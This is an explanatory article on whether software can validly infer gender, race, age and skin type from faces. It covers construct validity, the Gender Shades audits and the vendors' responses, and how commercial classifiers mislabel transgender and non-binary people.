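# Inferring race, gender and other sensitive characteristics from faces and other data: is the inference valid?

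## What it means to infer a characteristic from data

Software can guess a person's gender, race, age or sexual orientation from a photograph, and some of these from a medical scan or from a name and address. Most of these characteristics are protected attributes, meaning that the law forbids or limits unequal treatment based on them. Whether the software's label is a fact about the person depends on what the label reflects. It may reflect a visible feature, such as long hair. It may also reflect how people describe themselves, how strangers describe them, or an accident of data collection.

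Critics argue that nobody can tell a person's gender or race from their face, and that trying to do so harms people. Defenders of some uses reply that discrimination is often based on appearance and names, and that it can be impossible to measure without guessing who belongs to which group.

### One photograph, from camera to answer

Suppose a company wants an advertising screen that shows one advertisement to men and another to women. It needs a gender classifier, which is software that assigns a gender or sex label to a person from an image. Before anyone writes code, the company has to choose the categories. It picks "man" and "woman" because it has two advertisements, so the classifier can assign only those two labels.

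The engineers then gather many thousands of photographs. Each needs a label, which is the answer recorded for a training or test example. Asking the people in the pictures would be slow and often impossible, so annotators look at the faces and decide. In *Fairness is in the details* (2025), three non-experts judged each portrait, and the majority vote was recorded as the person's gender. Annotators tend to agree on gender. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), three workers reached a consensus on gender in 92.5% of the image regions they examined, but their agreement on age and ethnicity was moderate.

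The classifier is usually a neural network, a program that uses a very large number of adjustable values to turn an image's pixels into a score. During training, engineers feed it a photograph, compare the score with the label, and adjust the values slightly to bring the score closer to the label. They repeat this until the scores match the labels well. Nothing in the procedure refers to gender itself, so any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the annotators' choices helps the classifier match the labels, whether it is the shape of a jaw, lipstick or the wall behind the sitter. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, cite an experiment by Meister and colleagues (2023) in which features such as background color predicted gender even when the person was entirely removed from the image.

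For a new photograph, the network returns a score, such as 0.83 for "woman". This score can be read as a probability only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 83% of the photographs that score about 0.83 are labeled "woman". Even then, it is the probability that annotators would label the photograph "woman", which can differ from the probability that the person is a woman.

A threshold turns the number into a decision. Our passer-by sees the advertisement for women if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9. Raising a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases another. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes how websites that must keep out under-18s commonly admit only visitors whose estimated age is at least 25 and send everyone else to a stronger check, such as a document scan. Using the same age estimates but raising the threshold from 25 to 31 cut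 one vendor's rate of passing underage people from 2.9% to 0.3%, and increased the share of adults facing a needless check from 8.2% to 19.9%.

The effect of a wrong inference depends on how it is used. An advertising screen that mistakes a woman for a man shows her advertisements for men's shoes, but a lock on a women's changing room, running the same classifier, would shut her out. A researcher might run the classifier on thousands of film stills to compare the screen time of men and women, without caring about any single label. Dong and Wang call this last kind of use "imputation", meaning that the guessed labels serve only to audit or describe something in the aggregate.

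All of this is facial analysis, which assigns a face to a category or score. Facial recognition establishes who a person is by comparing the face with one stored photograph or searching through many. NIST, the US government's standards institute, tests analysis and recognition in separate programs, though both had the same name until May 2024 (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*). Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* and use the term "face characterization" for gender and age classifiers. A classifier can guess the gender of a million passers-by without identifying any of them. Recognition can also be used to find a person's gender without guessing it from the face. Dong and Wang suggest that a study of films would probably get more valid results by identifying the actors and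 looking up their biographies.

### Constructs and validity

Social scientists have long had tools for judging whether a result like the advertising screen's is right, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought them to computer science. A construct is a concept, such as socioeconomic status, that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must measure through something else. A researcher might use income as a proxy for status, meaning an observable quantity that stands in for the construct. The rule that turns a construct into something recorded is its operationalization. For the advertising screen, that rule consists of the two categories and the annotators' votes. Such a rule can give wrong results. For example, an artist with a fortune and a small income ranks low by income, but much higher on any sensible understanding of status.

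Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result, and a measurement can be reliable without being valid. For *SynPAIN* (2025), a dataset of computer-generated faces, two annotators agreed on the gender of every image. Their agreement is good evidence that people perceive these faces alike, but it can't be evidence about anyone's gender identity because the images don't show real people.

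Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, some of which bear directly on inference from faces and records. An operationalization has content validity if it covers what belongs to the construct and leaves out what does not. If the concept is contested, establishing this includes specifying which understanding of it is meant. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, lacks content validity because it counts arrests instead of crimes, and some arrests are mistaken while many crimes lead to no arrest. A gender classifier with two categories has a similar gap because it has no category for non-binary people.

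Convergent validity is agreement with other measurements of the same construct whose validity researchers have already established. The obvious way to check a gender classifier is to compare its output with how people describe their own gender. Agreement with a second classifier would prove little if both had learned from annotators' votes. Similarly, COMPAS would probably agree with other risk scores built on arrests, but this would be weak evidence of its validity. A measurement has discriminant validity if it doesn't mistakenly capture some other construct. A gender classifier that responds to background colors would have poor discriminant validity.

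Predictive validity is the extent to which a measurement predicts related facts that played no part in building it. It is easy to confuse with the accuracy that engineers report, which is how often a classifier reproduces the labels on photographs kept out of its training. Jacobs and Wallach take their example from a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that picked patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs and used the result as a measure of need. But Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, because Black patients had incurred different costs in the past from white patients with the same needs. For a measure of perceived gender, one could test whether it predicts which pronoun strangers use for a person.

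Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a measurement. A carpenter can measure someone's standing height accurately and build a kitchen counter to match, but the counter is useless if that person uses a wheelchair. Jacobs and Wallach include such effects in validity partly because measurements change what they measure. For example, a website that requires users to select "Male" or "Female" to open an account helps make those the only two options. They conclude that nobody should use a measurement whose consequences would compromise values we wish to uphold.

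Dong and Wang also consider consequences, but they separately ask about legitimacy, meaning whether a prediction deserves any authority over the person. They imagine an oppressive state with an algorithm that correctly picks out the people it wants to mistreat. The algorithm's predictions may be valid, but their authority is still illegitimate. Separating legitimacy from validity seems useful because people can then oppose such a system without claiming that it doesn't work.

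Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and none of these tests gives a simple pass or fail. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) adds that validation is an empirical task, so calling a number "gender" does not show that it measures gender.

### One person, three categories

A hypothetical woman, Ana, has a Black father from the Dominican Republic and a white mother. She ticks "Black" on forms, which is her self-identified category (the group a person states for themselves). Annotators who see only her photograph mostly choose "Hispanic", which is her perceived category (the group other people assign to a person). A hospital clerk once entered "White" in her file without asking her, and it remains her recorded category (the group entered for a person in an official or institutional record).

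Ana is made up, but mismatches like hers are well documented. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) cites health studies in which people's own answers about their race differed from their medical records, interviewers' judgments or death certificates. It also cites the sociologist Pamela Oliver's observation that one person's recorded race can change from record to record within a single jurisdiction. A recorded category may come from the person, an official's glance or an older file, and often nobody can tell which. Journalists at ProPublica used a Florida county's records to compare COMPAS scores for Black and white defendants, without knowing how the county had determined each defendant's race.

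The category people perceive depends on who is perceiving and what information they have. In a study for *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), 16 participants saw one face as Hispanic or Latino, 12 saw it as White, and one saw it as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Labeling the face by majority vote would have kept only the most common answer. For *VALID* (2023), a library of virtual characters, participants as a whole labeled one character White, while the Hispanic participants saw him as Hispanic. In Dong and Wang's example, someone reading the résumé of a woman named Alex may think she is a man, while an interviewer may think she is a woman.

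The right category depends on the question. Hanna and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Wendy Roth, match each category to its uses: the race that others see for studying racial profiling on the street, the box people tick on a form for disease rates, and identity in the person's own words for voting behavior. So if Ana wants to know whether a shop guard follows her because of her race, she may learn more from the annotators' answer than from her own. Gender labels from photographs are limited in the same way. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people in a large collection of web images, claims to give only perceived gender.

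### What "socially constructed" means

Social scientists widely describe race and gender as socially constructed. Following the philosopher Ian Hacking, Hanna and colleagues take this to mean that history, social forces and political power created or shaped these categories, and could have done so differently. In 1977 the US government adopted a standard of five groups, including Hispanics. In 1997 it made Hispanic origin an ethnicity separate from race and split Pacific Islanders from Asians, although people's faces had not changed.

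A category can be socially constructed and still be real. Money is a social construct, and people go hungry for lack of it. Hanna and colleagues argue that race has material effects, so they oppose replacing it in fairness research with "race-like" groups that an algorithm finds by itself.

Appearance can carry information about a socially constructed category. A vending machine can recognize a banknote by its appearance, although ink and paper are not what make it money. Similarly, skin color and facial features influence, but don't fully determine, how people identify themselves and how others see them. A classifier can therefore predict a social category much better than chance, but its success would not show that the category is a biological kind.

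Inferring observable features is a more modest aim, because skin tone, hair length and the presence of glasses are visible in the picture and reporting them involves no claim about identity. Even these features need a measurement rule, though. The annotators for *Fairness is in the details* used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale for skin and could hardly tell types III and IV apart, so the researchers merged the two types.

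### How a classifier can be 98% accurate and often wrong

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a two-category gender classifier matches annotators' labels for 98% of a group of people, and that those labels match self-identification for 80% of the same group. The classifier then matches self-identification for between 78% and 82% of the group, depending on whether it disagrees with the annotators about people they labeled correctly or people they mislabeled.

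Take 1,000 people. The annotators' labels agree with self-identification for 800 of them and disagree for 200. The classifier departs from the annotators on 20 people, and the answer depends on where those 20 fall. If all of them are among the 800, the classifier has turned 20 correct labels into wrong ones and matches self-identification for 780 people. If all are among the 200, it has turned 20 wrong labels into correct ones, since with two categories the only alternative to a wrong label is the right one, and it matches for 820. In general, if *k* of the 20 fall among the 200, the number of matches is

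800 − (20 − *k*) + *k* = 780 + 2*k*,

which runs from 780 to 820 as *k* goes from 0 to 20. The classifier matches self-identification between 78% and 82% of the time. If its departures from the annotators had nothing to do with the annotators' own mistakes, *k* would be about 4 and the figure 78.8%.

Better engineering would not help much. A classifier that copied the annotators perfectly would score 100% on the company's test but match self-identification only 80% of the time. In the best case, where the classifier matches self-identification 82% of the time, every disagreement with the annotators that the test counts as an error is a correction, so eliminating these "errors" would make the classifier worse. The 80% is also an average, and the labels may be wrong far more than 20% of the time for some groups, such as transgender people. The company can't detect any of this from its test,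 because the test data doesn't include self-identified categories.

The 98% still accurately measures how well the software predicts what annotators would say. That might be the relevant number for an audit of how strangers treat people based on their looks, provided the annotators resemble those strangers. But it is misleading for the company to present it as the rate at which the software gets people's gender right.

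### Age, where a birth date settles the matter

Age estimation uses the same cameras and the same kind of network, but the labels can come from birth dates. According to *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), the subject's age is known to the day in three of NIST's four large photograph collections, and to the year for police mugshots. A document may contain a false date, but the person still has an actual birth date, which no vote among observers could change.

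An evaluator who knows people's true ages can measure how far off an estimate is and whether the technology is improving. The best algorithm in NIST's 2014 test came within five years of the true age for 67% of images, with a mean absolute error (the average size of the error, in either direction) of 4.3 years. Rijo reports that the best 2024 algorithm reduced the error to 3.1 years on the same images. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* found errors still falling among the newest entries in May 2026. The best algorithm depends on the use, because rankings change with the threshold, the image resolution and the people in the pictures (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*), but all of these rankings are based on known ages.

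Birth dates also reveal errors that algorithms or annotators share. When NIST ran six algorithms on one person's daily self-portraits from a decade, all six overestimated the person's age by around five years. If the evaluators had only had those six estimates, or estimates from annotators who also guessed too high, they would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

The same evaluation has no such reference for ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a proxy. This puts everyone born in Nigeria in a single West African group, whether they are Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. In Hanaoka's figures, the mean error in estimated age ranges from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women.

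## Gender Shades: the 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers

No record settles a person's gender the way a birth date settles age, so anyone who tests a gender classifier first has to decide which answers count as correct. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) faced this problem in *Gender Shades*, the best-known test of such software. They examined whether products from three companies worked equally well for women and men with darker and lighter skin. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft, one of the three companies.

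Earlier tests could not answer this. NIST had found that gender classifiers were less accurate on women's faces than on men's. But it used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, and none of its ten countries was in Africa or the Caribbean. Public test collections were also unrepresentative. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection, so a classifier could mislabel every one of them and still be more than 95% accurate.

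### 1,270 members of parliament

Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with a high share of women, in countries where most people have dark skin or most have light skin. The portraits were easy to classify because the sitters cooperated and mostly faced the camera in good light. In April and May 2017 the researchers submitted the portraits to the services sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese provider Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that received the wrong label.

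| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The highest error rate of any system was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. This gap is not visible in overall accuracy. Microsoft's classifier was nearly 94% accurate overall but mislabeled one darker-skinned woman in five. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of each system's errors.

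The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of "female" labels that are wrong. Its numbers fit a simpler reading, the share of a group that gets the wrong label. Weighting Microsoft's four rates by the size of each group gives

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3,

which is exactly the overall rate in the table.

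Face++ mislabeled more than a third of darker-skinned women but almost no darker-skinned men, so nearly all its errors on darker faces were women labeled as men. A different threshold would probably have mislabeled fewer women and more men. Customers could not try one, because Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label. IBM also returned a confidence score, but Buolamwini and Gebru objected that none of the three companies let users choose the balance between the two kinds of error.

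### Skin type instead of race

Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the portraits by skin type rather than race for two reasons. People who identify as Black in the United States have skin of many shades, so a test on lighter-skinned Black people could miss a failure on darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time, which makes them hard to apply to a test set that includes portraits from both Senegal and Finland. Skin type is also more directly connected to the image. Default camera settings suit lighter skin, so darker-skinned faces are more likely to be badly exposed, which gives the software less information.

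"Gender Shades" classified skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The scale runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. Three of the six types can apply to people perceived as white, so the scale is coarse for most of the world's people. A full assessment also requires a questionnaire and an instrument that measures skin color, but the dermatologist who decided the audit's final labels had only photographs.

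The researchers merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker" to allow for labels that were off by one skin type in either direction. Merging does not help with people close to the dividing line, which falls between III and IV, the two types that the annotators for *Fairness is in the details* could hardly tell apart. The choice of countries reduces this problem, because the test set has no lighter-skinned people from Senegal or Rwanda and no darker-skinned people from Iceland, and only South Africa contributes many of both.

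Newer scales have not removed the difficulty. Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, compared two ways of computing skin tone from the colors in an image and concluded that the more widely used one may miss disparities affecting darker-skinned people. Lighting also strongly influences apparent skin tone. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) uses the ten-tone Monk scale and finds few faces in the five darkest tones in any of the collections it examines, including two designed for fairness testing.

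Skin type is also an incomplete substitute for race. The faces of racial groups differ on average in more than skin tone, as Kentrell Owens and colleagues have argued, so an audit that sorts only by skin can overlook the other differences. Buolamwini told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) that skin properties are more informative about accuracy gaps than self-identified race is. She also described a government-backed test of 11 facial recognition systems in which skin reflectance affected accuracy more than anything else. The test is good evidence about recognition, but its result may not carry over to gender classifiers. Some auditors now use both skin tone and race. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) combines skin tone with an automated race classifier.

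### What an error is

Three annotators, including both researchers, labeled each member of parliament female or male based on the person's name, a title or prefix such as "Ms", and the photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru state that the labels stand for people perceived as women or men. The companies did not specify in their documentation whether their labels referred to biological sex or gender identity. An "error" in the table is therefore a disagreement between the annotators' perception and a label that the company had not defined. If a classifier had labeled a transgender woman with the title "Ms" as male, the audit would have counted an error even if the company's label referred to sex at birth.

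This has little effect on the main result. The test set had about 271 darker-skinned women, and IBM's classifier labeled about 94 of them male. It labeled about one of some 385 lighter-skinned men female. Faulty reference labels could explain that difference only if the annotators had been wrong about some 90 women legislators, despite their names and titles, and about hardly any of the men. Sex, gender identity and perceived gender agree for the great majority of people, so the comparison between groups holds whichever of the three the vendors meant to classify.

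The names and titles also make these labels better than most. A classifier uses only the face, and annotators who saw only the face might make some of the same mistakes. A parliament's use of "Ms" is evidence from outside the image, and it often reflects what the person calls herself.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. The audit used official portraits of legislators, who are not a representative sample of the public, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday pictures. With only two gender labels, the audit gives no error rate for non-binary people or for transgender people as a group.

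### Whether dark skin was the cause

The European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones, so the classifiers might have been failing on poor photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this on the 437 South African members alone, whose portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones. Microsoft's classifier mislabeled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else in this subset. IBM's mislabeled 33.1% of the darker-skinned women and Face++'s 36.0%, close to their rates in the full set. Microsoft's perfect score on lighter-skinned women is weak evidence because the subset included only about 27 of them, but image quality cannot explain most of the gap.

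Skin color itself may not explain the errors either. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, digitally changed the skin type in photographs and found that it did not drive the errors. They also ruled out hair length by cropping out the hair. Their analysis pointed instead to differences in the structure of lips, eyes and cheeks across ethnic groups. It also showed that the classifier treated lip and eye makeup as strong signs of a female face, which they called a troubling stereotype.

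Most of these researchers worked at IBM, which had an interest in the answer. They also experimented on an open-source classifier, as *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) notes, so their evidence about the commercial products is indirect. Still, they altered skin color directly, whereas the original audit only showed that errors were more common with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru had suggested that darker skin might accompany face shapes or "gender display norms" that were rare in the training data. So skin type probably isn't the main reason the classifiers failed more often on people with darker skin.

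### The re-audit and the companies' replies

In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) report a second test on the same portraits in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to about 4% for Face++, and from 34.7% to 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This comparison fits the explanation that public embarrassment caused the other three to improve, but it cannot prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos a year earlier. According to Biometric Update, Buolamwini took the improvement on unchanged portraits as proof that the problem was not basically one of physics.

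Microsoft had announced its new version in June 2018. It had expanded its training and test data, collected more images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. Microsoft said these changes cut errors for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. Hanna Wallach, who later wrote *Measurement and Fairness* with Abigail Jacobs, advised the team. Her colleague Ece Kamar described the improvement as mainly a technical challenge.

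Amazon disputed the results. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, an executive at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version of the company's image-analysis service, had not disclosed a confidence threshold, and had used facial analysis to draw conclusions about facial recognition. Amazon had run its own test on more than 12,000 images from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between them.

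Wood's last criticism is fair, because a gender classifier's error rate does not measure how often a face recognition system picks the wrong suspect. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, makes the same point in *Note to Press* (2019), which criticizes newspapers that had confused gender classification with face recognition. But this distinction does not excuse a gender classifier's mistakes about gender.

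ITIF points out that IBM found an error rate of only 3.46% when it repeated the audit, compared with 16.97% in the re-audit. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident, while the auditors had counted every answer. Leaving out uncertain answers lowers the error rate, but it does not help the people whose answers are left out. In the original audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99% threshold would therefore leave darker-skinned women without an answer more often than lighter-skinned people, and an audit that ignored the missing answers would not show this inequality.

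Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reports her reply that a system can be highly confident and wrong, that customers often keep the default settings, and that some continue to use old versions. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition said it set no confidence threshold. Buolamwini also objected that Amazon had not published the demographic makeup of its test images. Even with that information, results by ethnic group could hide a failure on the darkest-skinned women in each group, the problem that led her and Gebru to use skin type.

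### Faces with self-identified race and gender

*Face the Facts* (2024), by Owens, Freiburger and colleagues, used people's own statements of their race and gender instead of the annotators' judgments. The researchers collected 1,492 photographs of people with neutral expressions from seven psychology databases that recorded those statements. Between December 2022 and May 2023 they ran the photographs through Rekognition, Kairos, Face++ and DeepFace, a freely available program. Microsoft and IBM no longer offered gender classification to the public.

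Rekognition labeled 98.4% of the faces correctly, Kairos 96.3%, Face++ 93.2% and DeepFace 72.5%. In all four systems, accuracy among women differed by race and was lowest for Black women. Accuracy among men did not differ significantly by race. DeepFace labeled only 20.22% of Black women as women. Random guessing would have labeled about 50% correctly, so DeepFace was systematically labeling Black women as men. Kairos labeled 164 Black women correctly and 16 incorrectly, an accuracy of 91%.

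Owens and colleagues changed the reference labels for both gender and race and still found the 2018 pattern, which makes it much harder to argue that the original gap came from the annotators. The photographs and people were different from those in 2018, so these percentages cannot show whether Rekognition or Face++ had improved. The source databases also recorded only women and men.

The researchers also blended the faces in each group into an average face. The average of the Black women whom the systems labeled as men looked darker-skinned than the average of those labeled correctly, and face shape seemed to differ too. Owens and colleagues conclude that darker skin underlies the errors, which conflicts with the IBM experiments. Average faces can't be used to separate the effect of skin color from that of features that often accompany it, so the experiments seem to be better evidence about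 causes, though they tested a different classifier. Average faces may be more useful for communicating the results. A sample of 223 Black participants judged the Kairos results more biased when they saw average faces than when they saw the counts. In a mostly white sample of 228, the difference was not significant.

Audits in 2025 and 2026 have widened from dedicated gender classifiers to general-purpose models. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely a model associates women's and men's faces with descriptions of occupations, which accuracy figures do not measure. *Refusal as silence* (2026) examines whether GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images and text, refuses to label gender in a photograph. It varies the gender that the user claims while keeping the photograph and the request the same.

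These newer tests have validity problems too. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) finds that they often measure a model's reactions to irrelevant image features instead of gender bias.

### Repair or abandon?

The audits persuaded many people that gender classifiers were more accurate for some groups than for others, but not that the remedy was to make them equally accurate. "Gender Shades" called on companies to close the gaps. Microsoft closed most of its gap within a year and treated the work as ordinary engineering. ITIF wanted companies to continue this work, with NIST assembling a representative set of faces and testing commercial services on it.

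The case for repair is strong where the aim is to count people. Suppose film researchers had used IBM's 2017 classifier on a cast of 100 women and 100 men. At the error rates in the table, it would have counted about 93 women if the cast was lighter-skinned, but only about 77 if the cast was darker-skinned. The study would have understated the number of darker-skinned women on screen. *Fairness is in the details* shows that auditors can correct statistically for a classifier's mistakes, but they need to know its error rates first. When those rates differ between groups, auditors need to measure them for each group, as *Gender Shades* did.

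Balancing the training data requires more photographs of the people the old data left out, and Buolamwini told Congress that companies and researchers often collect faces without consent. She also warned that better data might not be enough, because the improved systems still did worst on women of color. A classifier can also become more accurate without using a better concept of gender. If makeup helps predict the labels, a company can raise its score by training a classifier to rely on makeup more effectively, to the disadvantage of women who wear none.

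Others reject the goal. Owens and colleagues state that they are not trying to improve gender classifiers, and they quote the researcher Os Keyes: "a trans-inclusive system for non-consensually defining someone's gender is a contradiction". On this view, it is wrong for software to assign a gender to someone who hasn't been asked, even when the guess is correct, so equalizing error rates for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women would not address the objection.

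By 2019 Buolamwini was making a similar argument while also calling for better testing. She told Congress that labeling faces by race and gender can deny people the chance to identify themselves, and that governments and advertisers can abuse face-based tools however accurate they are. A classifier that identifies skin type fairly well could help police profile people. She asked for a moratorium on police use of facial analysis and recognition until regulations were in place.

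Her organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, now describes gender classification as the task the study used to demonstrate bias. By that account, the classifiers were examples used to show bias, not products worth perfecting, although the original paper did call for the companies to fix them.

Passing an audit can also be mistaken for proof that a product is fair in any use. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee warned that narrow standards could become "checkbox certification", with vendors calling a system fair regardless of how anyone uses it. The drop in Microsoft's error rate from 20.8% to 1.5% is a real improvement, but it doesn't show whether the software suits any particular purpose.

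Equal error rates are more useful in a study of films than in decisions about individuals, who can often be asked their gender. Even if the changing-room lock made equally few mistakes on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women, the women it shut out still couldn't get in by stating their gender.

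## How gender classifiers treat transgender and non-binary people

*Gender Shades* gave no error rates for transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex on their original birth certificate, or for non-binary people, whose gender is not simply man or woman. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) studied both groups in *How Computers See Gender*. They examined what ten commercial services could output, then ran four gender classifiers on photographs that people had posted under a hashtag for their gender.

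### The categories in ten services

Eight of the ten services had a gender classifier, and all eight sorted people into two categories. Seven used the labels "male" and "female", or their initials, under the heading "gender", so it is unclear whether they refer to sex or gender. The eighth, Clarifai, called its feature "gender appearance" and used "masculine" and "feminine", so it claimed only to describe how a person looks.

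Five of the eight also returned a probability. Kairos gave two scores that added up to 1, so a lower score for "female" meant a higher score for "male". Clarifai's classifier scored one young woman at 0.500002 for one category and 0.49997 for the other. An app that used only the higher-scoring label would treat this result the same as one with a score close to 1.

Companies also sold image labeling, which lists what the software detects in a picture, and these lists included gendered words. A single picture could receive the labels "boy", "daughter" and "son". Amazon's classifier gave one photograph a score of 0.992 for "female", while its image labeling gave the same word 0.612. The two products apparently had different rules for assigning gender.

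### 2,450 photographs from Instagram

Scheuerman and colleagues used self-identified gender categories instead of annotators' votes, because annotators may also misjudge transgender people. They asked seven queer, transgender or non-binary contacts which words people use for their gender, chose seven hashtags from the answers and collected 350 public Instagram photographs for each. They kept only clear, unfiltered pictures of a single face. They avoided services that might keep the photographs, such as Face++, and destroyed their own copies after the analysis.

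The table gives the percentage of photographs that received the matching label, which was "male" for #man and #transman and "female" for #woman and #transwoman.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
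| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every service did worse on both transgender hashtags than on #man and #woman. Amazon's classifier labeled 134 of the 350 #transman photographs (38%) female. With 350 photographs per hashtag, chance could shift each service's figure by at most about five percentage points, too little to explain a gap of that size. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies trained on few transgender people and on a narrower range of men than of women. This is a guess, because the companies did not publish their training data.

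A hashtag is better evidence of someone's gender than a stranger's vote, because it usually comes from the person in the picture. It is still a rough label, since many posts had more than one of the seven hashtags and a trans man might use #man, #transman or both. The #man photographs are therefore not a reliable sample of cisgender men (men whose gender matches their sex at birth). If some of the photographs showed trans men, the real gap between cisgender and trans men is probably wider than it appears in the table.

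A bigger problem is that people who use the hashtags may not be typical of trans people in general. A trans man who doesn't want strangers to know that he is transgender is unlikely to post a selfie under #transman, while someone early in transition may use the hashtag to find support. The study has no information on how long people had been transitioning or whether they took hormones. The 70.5% figure therefore applies to people who posted under #transman, and the classifiers might do better on trans men in general.

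### Why neither label fits a non-binary person

Scheuerman and colleagues assigned the zeros in the table rather than measuring them, because a classifier with two categories cannot return a correct gender for someone who belongs to neither. If Sam is non-binary, both "female" and "male" are wrong. A score of 0.5 would mean that the software could not choose between the two, not that it recognized Sam as neither. A service that withheld its answer would avoid an error but still wouldn't get Sam's gender right. More training photographs would not help, because each photograph of a non-binary person would need one of the same two labels.

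This argument assumes that the label refers to gender identity. If "female" meant only that strangers would take Sam for a woman, it could be true. One person in the study had written in capitals that their page was a non-binary zone and that nobody should call them "girl" or "she". Every classifier labeled this person female. That may accurately predict what strangers would call them, but it goes against the person's request.

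Adding a third category would create new problems. Non-binary people have no particular look in common, so annotators could only pick them out by stereotype. If the category did work, it would give hostile governments a way to find non-binary people. Scheuerman and colleagues urge designers to weigh the risks of training software to identify transgender people, and they conclude that no set of images can include everyone. Researchers have already built one collection of transgender faces by taking videos that people had posted online, without their knowledge or consent, according to Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*

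### How research papers define gender

The two categories were standard in computer science long before 2019. For *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) read 58 papers that developed or tested gender classifiers, published from 1995 to 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. About 95% of the papers assumed that gender has two categories, 72% that it cannot change, and 60% that it is a physical trait visible in the body. Among papers that focused on gender rather than using it to test a general method, 82% made this last assumption.

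The 95% figure is the most reliable of these, because it is easy to check whether a paper uses two gender labels. The 72% figure, for papers that treat gender as unchangeable, depends more on interpretation. In one paper, the researchers found a photograph labeled female and wrote that they suspected it showed a man in a wig. Keyes points out that they did not consider that the person might be transgender. Another paper listed gender, age and race as "biological traits", which is weaker evidence that the researchers thought gender could not change. Keyes alone read and classified the papers, so nobody checked these judgments independently.

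Keyes also found 12 studies, nearly all of social networks, that used gender classifiers as a research tool. None of them mentioned transgender people or any limitation of the software's categories. One compared the software's labels with what Twitter users wrote about themselves. Of the users who described themselves with words like "wife" or "mom", the software labeled 82% as female, and of those who chose words like "husband" or "dad", it labeled 86% as male. Some of the mismatches may come from profile pictures that show someone else. The comparison is still a more relevant test than the software's average confidence of 95%, which another study cited as a sign of reliability.

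### What misgendering does

To misgender someone is to refer to them as a gender they are not, for example by calling a woman "he". Hamidi and colleagues held phone interviews with 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology, about software that might misgender people. The interviewers described possible uses in marketing, security and robotics, and chose examples that were not obviously good or bad. The participants were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that software could recognize something as subjective as their gender, and worried about their privacy and what would happen when it was wrong.

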